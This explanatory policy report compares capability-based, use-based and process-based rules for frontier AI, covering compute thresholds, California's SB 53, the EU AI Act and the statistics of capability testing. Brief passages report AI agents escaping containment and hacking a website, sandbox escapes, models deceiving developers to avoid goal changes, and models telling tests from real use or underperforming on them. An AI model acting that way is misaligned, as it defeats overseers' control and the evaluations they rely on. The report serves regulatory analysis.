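# Should frontier AI rules target capabilities, uses, or developer management processes?

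## The three targets and the parts of a rule

Frontier AI models are the most capable current general-purpose AI models. They can write text and software, answer questions in many fields and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A few companies build them. Legislators who want to reduce the risks have three main options for what a law should target. A capability-based rule applies to the model itself and what it can do. A use-based rule applies to what a person or organisation does with an AI system, whichever model is inside it. A process-based rule requires developers to plan for, manage and document risk, but largely lets them choose the methods.

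The search for software flaws shows how differently these rules work. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Defenders and attackers do the same work to find such flaws, but defenders repair them and attackers use them to break in. Anthropic therefore gave the model first to a limited group of companies and open-source developers, under the name Project Glasswing. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared large US technology firms that had this early access with Chinese and Russian firms that did not. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to the others and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, and Mosk found no evidence that attackers exploited the additional flaws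 disclosed. These results are encouraging, but they come from a restricted release and cannot show what would have happened if attackers had received the model on the same day as defenders.

They may not have to wait long for something similar. In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai warned that its new model GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would delay the public download by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that the newest version of Anthropic's Mythos finds flaws better than its predecessor.

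Under a capability-based rule, a developer would have to test such a model before release and, if it scored above a set threshold, withhold it or restrict access. The restriction would affect a hospital's security team as well as a criminal gang, because the rule depends only on what the model can do. A use-based rule would distinguish between them by making it an offence to break into someone else's computer but not to scan one's own code. However, the developer could release the model to anyone, and the law would mostly apply after an attack. A process-based rule would require the developer to have and follow a written procedure for assessing the danger and deciding on release, but would not dictate the decision. Anthropic's limited release and Z.ai's two-week delay could both comply, although their outcomes are very different.

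### How developers build and release a model

Most terms in the debate refer to a point in a model's life cycle at which a rule could apply. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, provides convenient definitions.

Development begins with pretraining, in which the model learns patterns from a very large dataset, mainly by predicting the next piece of text. Developers then refine the model in post-training, for example through reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs, such as a correct proof or a program that runs, and penalises undesirable ones. Both stages adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output.

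Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Laws tend to set their thresholds at 10^25 or 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 25 or 26 zeros). Which operations count toward the total is a legal question, because developers keep modifying models after the original training run.

Developers and customers usually surround a model with tools and software, known as scaffolding, that let it run code, search the web or call on other models. A model that can only discuss a software flaw poses a different sort of risk once it can run programs to test it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a system's abilities and dangers now come partly from its scaffolding and from the computing power available while it answers, neither of which is a property of the trained model.

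A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do a specified task, especially a dangerous one. For example, evaluators may give the model short computer security exercises or have it try to break into a simulated network over many steps. A high score is fairly strong evidence that the model has the ability, but a low score is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the testers may have used poor scaffolding or the model may have performed below its ability. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often.

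Internal deployment means that the developer uses a model inside the company, perhaps to write code or do research, whether or not it later releases the model. A law that takes effect only at release does not cover this use.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot watch how people use it or recall the copies. This matters for any rule that depends on controlling access. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight model it had tested trailed the closed frontier by four to seven months in computer security, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. If that is right, a limited release gives defenders months before open-weight models catch up.

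### Trigger, duty, check and sanction

The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter in a 2018 study of safety rules for hazardous industries, describes a regulator as the government body that creates a command, monitors compliance and imposes consequences on those who fail to comply. A rule therefore has three parts: a duty, a check and a sanction. A fourth part, the trigger, comes before these and determines whether the law covers a company or model at all. The trigger deserves separate treatment in AI because there is no agreed definition of a frontier model. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* observes that no one can enforce or obey a rule about a category of product without a way to tell which products belong to it.

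California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), signed in September 2025, has all four parts. GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the full text.

- **Trigger.** The law covers a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The heavier duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.
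- **Duty.** These larger developers must write, publish and follow a frontier framework, a policy on how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model.
- **Check.** Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The larger ones must also send it regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law protects employees who report dangers or violations.
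- **Sanction.** The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, and a developer's failure to follow its own framework counts as one.

SB 53 has a separate provision on internal use because it defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. Under that definition, a developer that kept a powerful model to itself would never deploy it. Nearly all of the checks rely on what the company or its staff choose to report.

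SB 53's trigger and its duty have different targets. The trigger depends on the number of operations used to train a model and on the company's revenue. The duty concerns how the company manages risk, and the law sets no limit on what a model may be able to do. It is therefore partly right to call SB 53 either a model-based law or a process-based law.

Ball and Ramakrishnan write that a law can use a model's technical features to determine which companies it covers, then regulate each company's activities as a whole. This includes matters that are not about models, such as how the company guards secret algorithms or screens employees who might sabotage its safety systems. They consider this a sensible intermediate step but would prefer an entity-based trigger, such as yearly spending on AI research, because a trigger tied to a model's technical features goes out of date as the technology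 changes.

Use-based laws can be mixed in the same way. Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example of use-based regulation is HB 1709, a Texas bill under consideration until March 2025. Its trigger was the use of an AI system to make decisions with a material effect on a person's access to jobs, banking, health care and similar things. Its duty was largely a process, since developers, distributors and business users would all have had to write risk management plans and impact assessments. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that the bill defined "decision" so broadly that an employer might have needed an impact assessment to advertise a job on social media. This objection is persuasive against combining that trigger with that duty, but much less so against a law that simply prohibits a few harmful uses.

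### Three kinds of regulation and when each one suits

Older research on regulation helps most with the duty. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort regulations by whether government intervenes at the planning, acting or output stage of a firm's work.

Technology-based regulation intervenes at the acting stage and specifies the equipment to use or the steps to follow. Performance-based regulation intervenes at the output stage. It might limit workers' exposure to a chemical and let the employer choose between better ventilation and a different chemical. Management-based regulation intervenes at the planning stage. Under the American rules for meat and poultry plants, a firm must identify the hazards in its production line, find the points at which it can control them, set its own limit for each point, monitor the limits and keep records. The government inspects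 the plan and the records, and can take its own samples. Process-based rules for AI developers are also management-based regulation.

Coglianese and Lazer observe that if information and enforcement cost nothing, all three would work equally well. Government could write an endlessly detailed technology standard and revise it with every invention. In practice both are expensive, and firms usually know more than government about how their own operations cause harm, but they lack sufficient motive to act on that knowledge or share it. The best choice therefore depends on what government can find out at reasonable cost, which depends on two conditions.

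For Coglianese and Lazer, the choice between types of regulation depends on how alike the regulated firms are and how easily government can measure the results it cares about, or something closely correlated with them. They count a sector as homogeneous only if most firms have similar operations at a given time and their technology is stable over time. When firms are alike and results are measurable, technology-based and performance-based rules are both workable. Performance-based rules have the advantage when firms differ but results are measurable, and technology-based rules have it when firms are alike but results are hard to measure. The case for management-based regulation is strongest when firms differ and results are hard to measure. Even then, they add, its benefits are only potential, because a firm may write an excellent plan and neglect it, or plan for its own interests rather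 than the public's.

In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum apply this reasoning to AI and conclude that management-based regulation fits best. They argue that AI varies too much and changes too fast for fixed design standards or uniform performance tests. They allow an exception for narrow applications, such as a car's AI-assisted brakes, which can undergo the same test as any other brakes.

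Their argument covers all of AI, from cancer screening to hiring software, but frontier developers are a much more uniform group. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten of them in the United States. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, a model that used reinforcement learning to reason before answering, basically all the other frontier companies copied the approach. The firms therefore resemble one another at any given moment, but the way the whole industry built its models changed within months. Coglianese and Lazer don't consider a sector homogeneous if its technology is unstable, so the case against detailed technology standards still holds, though more because the technology changes quickly than because the firms differ.

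It is harder to say whether government can measure the results. The result that matters most is a catastrophe that has not happened, so a regulator has to measure a proxy instead. Coglianese and Lazer give the example of carbon dioxide emissions, which a regulator can calculate from a plant's inputs without a detector on the chimney. A compute threshold similarly relies on the amount of computation used in training to predict how dangerous a model will be. A capability evaluation is meant to be a closer proxy, because it tests for the dangerous ability itself. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute distinguishes a hazard, the possibility of future harm, from harm that people actually suffer, and argues that harm arises from a model's interaction with users, organisations and institutions. On that view, a test of the model alone measures the wrong thing, and those who put AI to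 a particular use should have the duty to assess risk. The results of Project Glasswing lend this some support, since the ability to find flaws did not by itself lead to more attacks. The choice between capability-based and process-based rules therefore depends largely on how closely evaluations track danger. If they track it closely, performance-based regulation of frontier models is feasible despite the pace of change, and if they do not, the case for regulating management is much stronger.

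### Means and ends, narrow and broad

The National Academies use a slightly different scheme, a two-by-two grid. A regulation can command a means (an action to take or avoid) or an end (an outcome to reach or prevent). It can also address one contributor to a problem ("micro") or the whole problem ("macro"). For each combination, the table gives an industrial example from the National Academies and the kind of AI rule that fits best.

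| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | Install a particular type of valve. *AI: do not use a system for a prohibited purpose (use-based).* | Ensure that an electrical part passes a shock test. *AI: do not release a model that shows a specified dangerous ability (capability-based).* |
| **Broad** | Establish and carry out a safety management programme. *AI: write and follow a frontier framework (process-based).* | Keep the workplace free from recognised hazards. *AI: pay for any catastrophe that the model causes (liability).* |

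A particular law can depart from these typical positions. The Texas bill targeted uses but imposed a broad duty to manage risk. A capability-based law could impose a narrow duty by requiring a specific safeguard on every model above a certain score.

According to The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017), people sometimes mislabel management requirements as "performance-based". The grid also makes this difference clear. A performance-based regulation requires a result and lets the firm choose how to achieve it, whereas a management-based regulation prescribes the firm's actions (analyse, plan, train, review) and need not set any result.

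None of the three AI targets falls in the broad-ends corner, where the law names the disaster to avoid and penalises whoever causes it. California came close to such a rule for frontier developers with SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed. It would have required developers of models above a compute threshold to submit safety plans and to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million. The attorney general could have sought damages if they failed to take that care and such harm followed. The bill thus combined a trigger based on the model with one duty about management and another about outcomes.

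## Deciding which developers and models are covered

Most laws on frontier AI use training compute to identify the models they cover. This measure appeals to legislators because larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, and a developer can estimate the size of a run before it begins. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so a fixed threshold can gradually stop covering the models its drafters had in mind.

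### From parameters and tokens to a threshold

The usual estimate of pretraining compute is C = 6ND, where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (essentially the weights), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations the computer performs per parameter for each training token. Predicting the next token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter based on the right answer takes about four more. Many large models use only some of their parameters on any given token, and for those N is the number of active parameters. The formula ignores some smaller computations, but it is accurate enough to show which side of a threshold a model is likely to fall on.

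Take a model with 500 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13) = 9.9 × 10^25

That is just under California's threshold of 10^26 operations. Training a model with 150 billion active parameters on 11 trillion tokens takes about 10^25 operations, the European Union's threshold.

### How laws define a frontier model

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, contained two definitions of the models it covered. The first, as the Institute for Law & AI explains, covered large, broadly trained models that performed well at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Models with safeguards against those uses were still covered. The second, which was to apply until the Department of Commerce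 wrote its own, covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The threshold for biology was a thousand times lower, so the order's drafters did not think that a given amount of compute was equally dangerous in every field.

The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are models with "high-impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, but a developer can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, after considering evidence such as benchmark results, the quality of the training data and the number of users. It can amend the threshold, for example when algorithms improve.

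The May 2024 version of California's SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as models that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well on general benchmarks as a model trained with that much compute in 2024. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators dropped the second criterion and added a requirement that the training run cost more than $100 million. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the early version would have covered capable models that needed little compute, while the final one would have exempted models that used a lot of compute after it became cheap.

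SB 53 went through similar changes. According to a July 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly, a committee added a revenue test of $100 million to avoid overburdening small start-ups. By September the figure was $500 million. According to a later Assembly analysis, legislators also excluded models below the compute threshold and removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer. The state's Department of Technology now only recommends updates to the legislature, the first by 1 January 2027 and then every year, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

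| Definition | Compute threshold | Other test | How the tests combine | Who can change the compute figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (placeholder) | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | None | Not applicable | Department of Commerce |
| SB 1047 (final version, vetoed) | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Both required | A state agency, from 2027 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | High-impact capabilities, or designation by the Commission | Any one is enough | European Commission |
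| SB 53 (California) | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties | Both required for the heavier duties | Legislature |

An agency can revise a coverage threshold faster than a legislature can amend a statute, and it usually knows more about the technology. But the Institute for Law & AI warns that opponents can challenge an agency's definition in court on grounds that they could not use against a statute. Setting the threshold in a statute avoids those challenges, but the number may be wrong within a year or two.

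### What counts as training compute

The formula covers pretraining, which used to account for nearly all training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that early proponents of compute thresholds assumed pretraining made up about 99 per cent of the total. By mid-2025, industry observers put post-training at 10 to 20 per cent, and many expected that share to grow.

This can decide whether the law covers a model. Suppose the model in the first example has finished pretraining at 9.9 × 10^25 operations. If post-training makes up 10 to 20 per cent of the final total, that total is between 1.1 and 1.24 × 10^26. SB 53 settles this case because it counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Ball and Ramakrishnan list other cases that are harder to settle.

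Training runs often fail partway, and the developer then restarts from an earlier saved copy. If a fault forces the developer in the example to repeat 2 per cent of the run, its chips have performed slightly more than 10^26 operations in pretraining alone, although the model has learned nothing extra. Someone has to decide whether to count the repeated work, and whether to count an experimental training technique that uses a lot of compute and doesn't improve the model.

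Synthetic data, meaning text that one model writes for another to learn from, can involve much larger amounts of computation. Writing a token takes only the two operations per parameter needed for prediction. A model with 500 billion active parameters that writes 10 trillion tokens therefore performs 10^25 operations, which equals the EU threshold before the new model has trained on any of that text. Counting this computation toward the new model's total can push a small model over the threshold because of the work another model did, but excluding it lets a developer shift much of the computation into generating data, where it isn't counted.

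Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask about models that keep learning after release. If the law counted all the compute used to run such a model, it would eventually cover almost any popular model. They then imagine a covered model that discovers a more efficient architecture, which its developer uses to train a powerful successor with less compute than the threshold. The successor's compute total would not reflect its dependence on the covered model.

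They accept that legislators could answer all of these questions, but object that the answers would be complicated, would soon go out of date and might differ from state to state. Differences between states have become a more pressing concern since they wrote in July 2025, as California, New York and Illinois have all enacted frontier AI laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). If their regulators count differently, one state could cover a model that another exempts. Developers would also have a reason to choose whichever accounting method kept them below the threshold, and regulators would have to audit training runs to stop them.

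### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

The best evidence so far on how well the 10^26 threshold works comes from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 4 December 2026) discloses that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took "considerably less". Kaplan adds that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

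The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, which reports that Sam McCandlish, also of Anthropic, clarified that the figure covers post-training.

The word "most" leaves room for exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, the forum commenter Vladimir Nesov notes that the disclosure is consistent with Anthropic's larger Mythos and Fable models having used more than 10^26 operations, and guesses that they did. If so, Anthropic remains a frontier developer under SB 53, because one model above the threshold is enough, and it would still have to keep a frontier framework. But some duties apply model by model. The National Law Review explains that a frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A Claude model below 10^26 is not a frontier model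 under the law, however capable it is, so releasing it would not trigger that requirement. The law would not apply at all to a rival that built only models below the threshold.

A well-known gap in SB 53's coverage may not have been caused by the law's compute threshold. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that OpenAI's agents had broken out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. The state said that the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. A law can cover a company without requiring it to report a particular event, so the state's statement alone is not evidence against the compute threshold.

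Anthropic's disclosure also shows how poorly outsiders can measure compute. Nesov had estimated that the Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations to pretrain, well above California's line. After the disclosure, Nesov revised the guess from 650 billion active parameters to 450 billion, and from 120 training tokens per parameter to 60. Those changes cut the 6ND estimate by a factor of four, to 7.3 × 10^25, which is below California's line but still seven times the EU's. Part of the uncertainty came from not knowing what numerical precision Anthropic had used in training, since the same chips perform more operations per second at lower precision. The developer can easily count its own operations.

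### How quickly a compute threshold goes out of date

Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in what models can do. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that costs 10^26 operations today will cost 10^26 / 6^t after t years:

- after one year, about 1.7 × 10^25 operations;
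- after two years, about 2.8 × 10^24 operations.

The compute needed for a given capability falls below the EU's threshold after about 15 months, which is also the time between the signing of SB 53 in September 2025 and the deadline for the first official recommendations on its definitions. A capability that required 10^26 operations at signing would therefore require only about 1.1 × 10^25 by the deadline, and the legislature would still have to pass an amendment.

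The rate of efficiency growth is uncertain. Nesov guesses that new methods in 2026 made pretraining about three times as efficient. If efficiency tripled each year instead of growing sixfold, the compute needed for a given capability would take about 25 months to fall tenfold, instead of 15. Legislators would have more time, but they would still need to update a compute threshold after setting it.

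SB 1047's critics expected its threshold to cover too many models, because compute gets cheaper and more companies would be able to afford 10^26 operations. In a few years, it might cover an unremarkable model from an ordinary company and also miss a dangerous one that a more skilful company trained with less compute. Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on what the law is for. A law meant to give early warning of new abilities at the frontier needs a threshold that rises as the largest models grow, but a law meant to control a known danger, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, needs one that falls about as fast as algorithms improve.

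Training compute also excludes the computation a model uses to produce each answer, and OpenAI's o1 did better on many tasks when it used more of that computation. Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini, a much smaller version that outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics. They also ask whether hundreds of small models working in parallel are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less compute to train.

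### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather base coverage on the company. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI models in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current year. They offer the figure only as an illustration, and suggest a law could count spending on compute instead, or combine the two.

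Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with drug companies and banks, which American law regulates differently. Drug regulation focuses mainly on the individual product, which takes years to develop, and what the company does after a drug leaves the factory rarely makes it more dangerous. Financial regulation focuses much more on the institution, because its products change quickly and a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks, because a widely used model needs constant monitoring and a weakness in one of the company's systems can spread to the others. For instance, a misaligned model might help train its successor or monitor the company's security.

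A company-based trigger also avoids most of the counting problems. It would cover a large developer whether it trained one enormous model or twenty efficient ones, and whether it released them or used them privately to trade on financial markets. Anthropic's disclosure strengthens this argument considerably, because some of the models that advanced the frontier in 2026 fell below 10^26 but came from a large, well-known company that a spending test could easily have identified.

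The approach works less well for companies that spend little. In late 2024 the Institute for Law & AI estimated that a training run of 10^26 operations would cost more than $100 million. If reaching a given capability cost $100 million, efficiency gains of sixfold a year would cut that to about $3 million in two years, even if the price of compute stayed the same. The company would also need staff, data and experiments, but it could spend many times that amount and remain far below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan see excluding small firms as an advantage because it spares start-ups and lets a small regulator concentrate on the frontier. This holds only while small firms stay well behind, and the lag that AISI measured for open-weight models has already shrunk to months.

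Open weights create a further problem because a company can modify a model it did not train. SB 1047 would have covered anyone who used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million to fine-tune a covered model. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less than that, so neither this provision nor a spending test would cover the people most likely to do it. California's revenue test could miss a developer that gives its model away, however many people download it, or a start-up that has raised billions from investors but has nothing to sell yet, because either may have little revenue.

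Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, gets around both kinds of trigger. The company copying the stronger model's abilities has a small training run and a small research budget because the original developer has already paid for the expensive work. A law could count the stronger model's compute toward the new model's total, but a regulator would first have to prove where the training data came from.

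Companies might also split themselves up to avoid coverage. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention that a law may need to cover closely related groups of entities, but their sample text refers only to "an individual or entity". Read literally, it would miss a group with three subsidiaries that each spent $900 million. SB 53 adds affiliates' revenues together but does not do the same for compute. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power on a model to meet the threshold. If one affiliate performed 8 × 10^25 operations and another performed the next 4 × 10^25, the model would exceed the 10^26 threshold, but neither affiliate would have done so alone. A court might well disregard the arrangement, but it would be simpler to count affiliates' compute together, as the law already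 does with their revenue.

California may end up relying less on any threshold. In November 2026, the Governor of California published recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) that include baseline standards for all AI companies. Taken literally, this would close the gap for small developers but impose on start-ups the burden the revenue test was supposed to spare them.

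### When a discovered danger is the trigger

Compute and spending are only proxies, but Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that covering models found to be dangerous instead would give developers a reason not to test them. A company that tested its model thoroughly and found a dangerous ability would come under the law, while a company that never ran the test would not. The public depends heavily on developers for information about these risks, so discouraging testing could do real damage.

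Their second objection is that some dangerous properties may emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure, so a developer could not know at the outset whether the law would apply. Researchers also disagree about which properties matter. For example, some experiments suggest that models may deceive their developers to avoid having their goals changed, but it is unclear how well those experiments predict behaviour in ordinary use.

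The incentive problem is serious but doesn't affect every capability test equally. Developers want to publish high scores on general benchmarks because the scores attract customers. A trigger based on general performance, like the one in the May 2024 version of SB 1047, therefore gives them much less reason to avoid testing than a trigger based on skill with pathogens. The problem also shrinks if compute or spending determines which companies are covered, because the law can then require those companies to test for dangerous abilities and they gain nothing by remaining ignorant.

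### Compute as an early filter

The best argument for keeping compute thresholds is that they don't need to identify dangerous models accurately if they are used only to decide which models deserve a closer look. California's statute provides reasonable criteria for such a filter. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the Department of Technology must consider whether developers can tell before training or deployment that the law will cover them, how complicated it is to determine coverage, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

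Compute does well on the first of these, since a developer has to plan a large run in advance. It is also fairly simple for models not close to the threshold. Verification is harder than defenders of compute thresholds often suggest. The Institute for Law & AI describes training compute as easy to measure, monitor and verify, but Nesov's fourfold error suggests this is true only for someone with access to the developer's records, which a regulator would need a right to inspect.

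Spending meets the same criteria quite well. Companies budget in advance, and auditors can examine their accounts, although they would have to decide which salaries and chips belong to frontier research. Unlike spending, compute can identify a newcomer that trains one very large model on a total budget below $1 billion. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, despite the gains from better algorithms. Nesov argues that the most dangerous capabilities may continue to need a lot of it. He guesses that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations. If so, a model of the same ability would still need about 10^26 after a threefold gain in efficiency.

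Spending and compute tests therefore work better as alternatives than as joint requirements. A spending test would cover efficient models from large companies, and a compute test would cover large training runs by smaller ones. SB 53 instead applies its heavier duties only to developers with both high compute and high revenue. Requiring both made sense as a way to limit the burden on business, but after Anthropic's disclosure it looks like the wrong way to identify capable models.

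The compute threshold should also be lower than 10^26 if the aim is to catch known dangers. Lowering it to 10^25 would restore about 15 months of coverage at the rate Ho and colleagues estimate. It would also cover more models that are harmless. That is tolerable if the initial duty is light, such as notifying the regulator and running a standard set of tests, and if developers can rebut the presumption, as they can in the EU.

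Even then, a small company could distil a dangerous model for a few million dollars and stay below both thresholds. Of the definitions compared here, only the EU's lets a regulator cover such a model, because the Commission can designate a model based on its capabilities. Designation may come soon enough if customers use the model through the developer's own servers, but if the company has published the weights, people will already have copies by the time the Commission acts.

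## Setting limits on what a model can do

Regulators can use compute and spending to identify which models need closer scrutiny, but the law must also specify what developers have to do next. A capability-based rule makes release depend on a test, so its effectiveness depends on how accurately the test measures the danger.

### From a named danger to a release decision

Legislators who want to stop untrained people from using AI to break into company networks must first describe the ability precisely enough to test. "Dangerous hacking skill" is too vague, but "takes control of a simulated network of 20 computers, starting from outside it, without an expert's help" can be tested. A model could still fail that test and be very good at another kind of attack, such as tricking staff into revealing their passwords.

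Evaluators then build the network and decide many details that affect the score, including which software the network runs, whether anyone defends it, how long the model gets, and whether partial success counts. A statute can't reasonably contain all this, so in practice the legislature would name the danger and an agency or standards body would write the test.

Next, evaluators try to draw out the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. They give it good tools, plenty of computing time and repeated attempts, and may train it further so that it stops refusing. Elicitation can make a large difference on long tasks. If an attack has ten steps and the model gets each one right 80 per cent of the time, it completes the whole attack in 0.8^10, or 11 per cent, of attempts. If the same model can notice a failed step and retry it up to twice, its success rate per step rises to 1 −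 0.2^3, or 99.2 per cent, and it completes the attack 92 per cent of the time.

Finally, the regulator compares the score with one or more thresholds. If the score is below the lowest threshold, the developer can release the model to everyone. Above it, the developer might have to add safeguards or sell only to vetted customers, and above a higher threshold it could not release the model at all. These thresholds are hard to set because test scores rank models fairly well but are a poor measure of how much more capable one model is than another. A rise from 40 to 50 per cent on a set of hacking tasks could give a real attacker almost no extra help or a great deal.

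The law also has to distinguish capability from propensity and risk, which people often confuse with it. Capability is what a model can do when someone makes a serious effort to draw it out. Propensity is how the model tends to behave in ordinary use, including how often it refuses to write malicious software or does something harmful that nobody asked for. Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm, which also depend on who uses the model, what safeguards surround it and how well potential victims protect themselves.

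Training a model to refuse makes it less likely to help attackers but leaves most of its capability intact. The public version will therefore score lower on a test than the same model without refusals, so the law must specify which score counts. Executive Order 14110 judged models by their capabilities regardless of safeguards. That is the right choice for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can train the refusals away. It is stricter than necessary for a model that runs only on the developer's servers, if its safeguards have held up against people trying hard to defeat them.

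### What a run of failures proves

Failures are weaker evidence than successes, and simple arithmetic shows how much weaker.

Let p be the model's true success rate per attempt, and suppose the attempts are independent. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95 per cent upper limit on p is the rate at which a run of failures that long would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

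(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If testers make 100 attempts without a success, the upper limit on the model's success rate, at 95 per cent confidence, is 2.95 per cent. At that rate, the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once in 100 attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.0295)^100, or 95 per cent. A test with no successes therefore doesn't rule out a high chance that an attacker will succeed. The confidence level and the attacker's chance of success are both 95 per cent because the testers and the attacker make the same number of attempts.

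Testers need to make many more attempts than an attacker will before they can be confident that the attacker will probably fail. The table shows how many attempts they need, with no successes, to be 95 per cent confident that the attacker's overall chance of success is below 5 per cent.

| Attacker's attempts | Highest tolerable success rate per attempt | Failed test attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
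| 1 | 5% | about 60 |
| 10 | 0.5% | about 580 |
| 100 | 0.05% | about 5,800 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | about 58,000 |

The burden of proof matters as much as the threshold. Suppose the law sets the limit at a 1 per cent success rate and a model fails all 100 test attempts. The model can be released if the regulator must show that it exceeds the limit, but not if the developer must show that it is below the limit. The developer would need 299 failures in a row, or 473 attempts if the model succeeds once.

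These numbers overstate some dangers. An attacker searching downloaded software for flaws can realistically make thousands of attempts, because each failure wastes only computing time. But a failed intrusion into a live bank may alert its security team, and a failed laboratory procedure can set an attacker back weeks. Attempts also aren't fully independent, since a model that lacks essential knowledge will fail every time. An agency should therefore set the number of attempts separately for each danger, based on how many an attacker could realistically make.

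### Why results go out of date

A test result applies to a model with particular tools and a particular budget. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains why this is awkward for regulators. When new abilities came mainly from larger-scale pretraining, regulators could roughly predict a model's abilities from the resources used to train it, and prepare. Now users can get better performance by paying for more computing time per answer, so a model's score depends on how much they spend. A test that allows $10 of computing per attempt is poor evidence of what an attacker could do with $10,000.

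Later training changes the model itself, so a law can require the developer to repeat the tests after any substantial modification. This doesn't work for open-weight models, because other people make the modifications and nobody can withdraw the original. The first test would have to allow for improvements others might make later, either by setting a lower threshold for open-weight models or by testing them after evaluators have fine-tuned them.

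Capability tests also become less informative as models improve. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes half the time. The tasks behind its original measurements mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026). Once a model can do nearly all the tasks in a set, the set no longer gives an upper limit on its ability. Evaluators can still show that the model has passed a threshold, but they can't show that it is below a higher one, which is what a developer seeking permission to release it needs to show.

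METR has since built harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on the tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold each year. At that rate, if an agency set a threshold at four times the best current horizon, frontier models would reach it in about seven months. Replacing tests that have become too easy takes a lot of expert labour. Timing two skilled people on each of 50 tasks that last 32 hours takes 3,200 hours of work before any model is tested.

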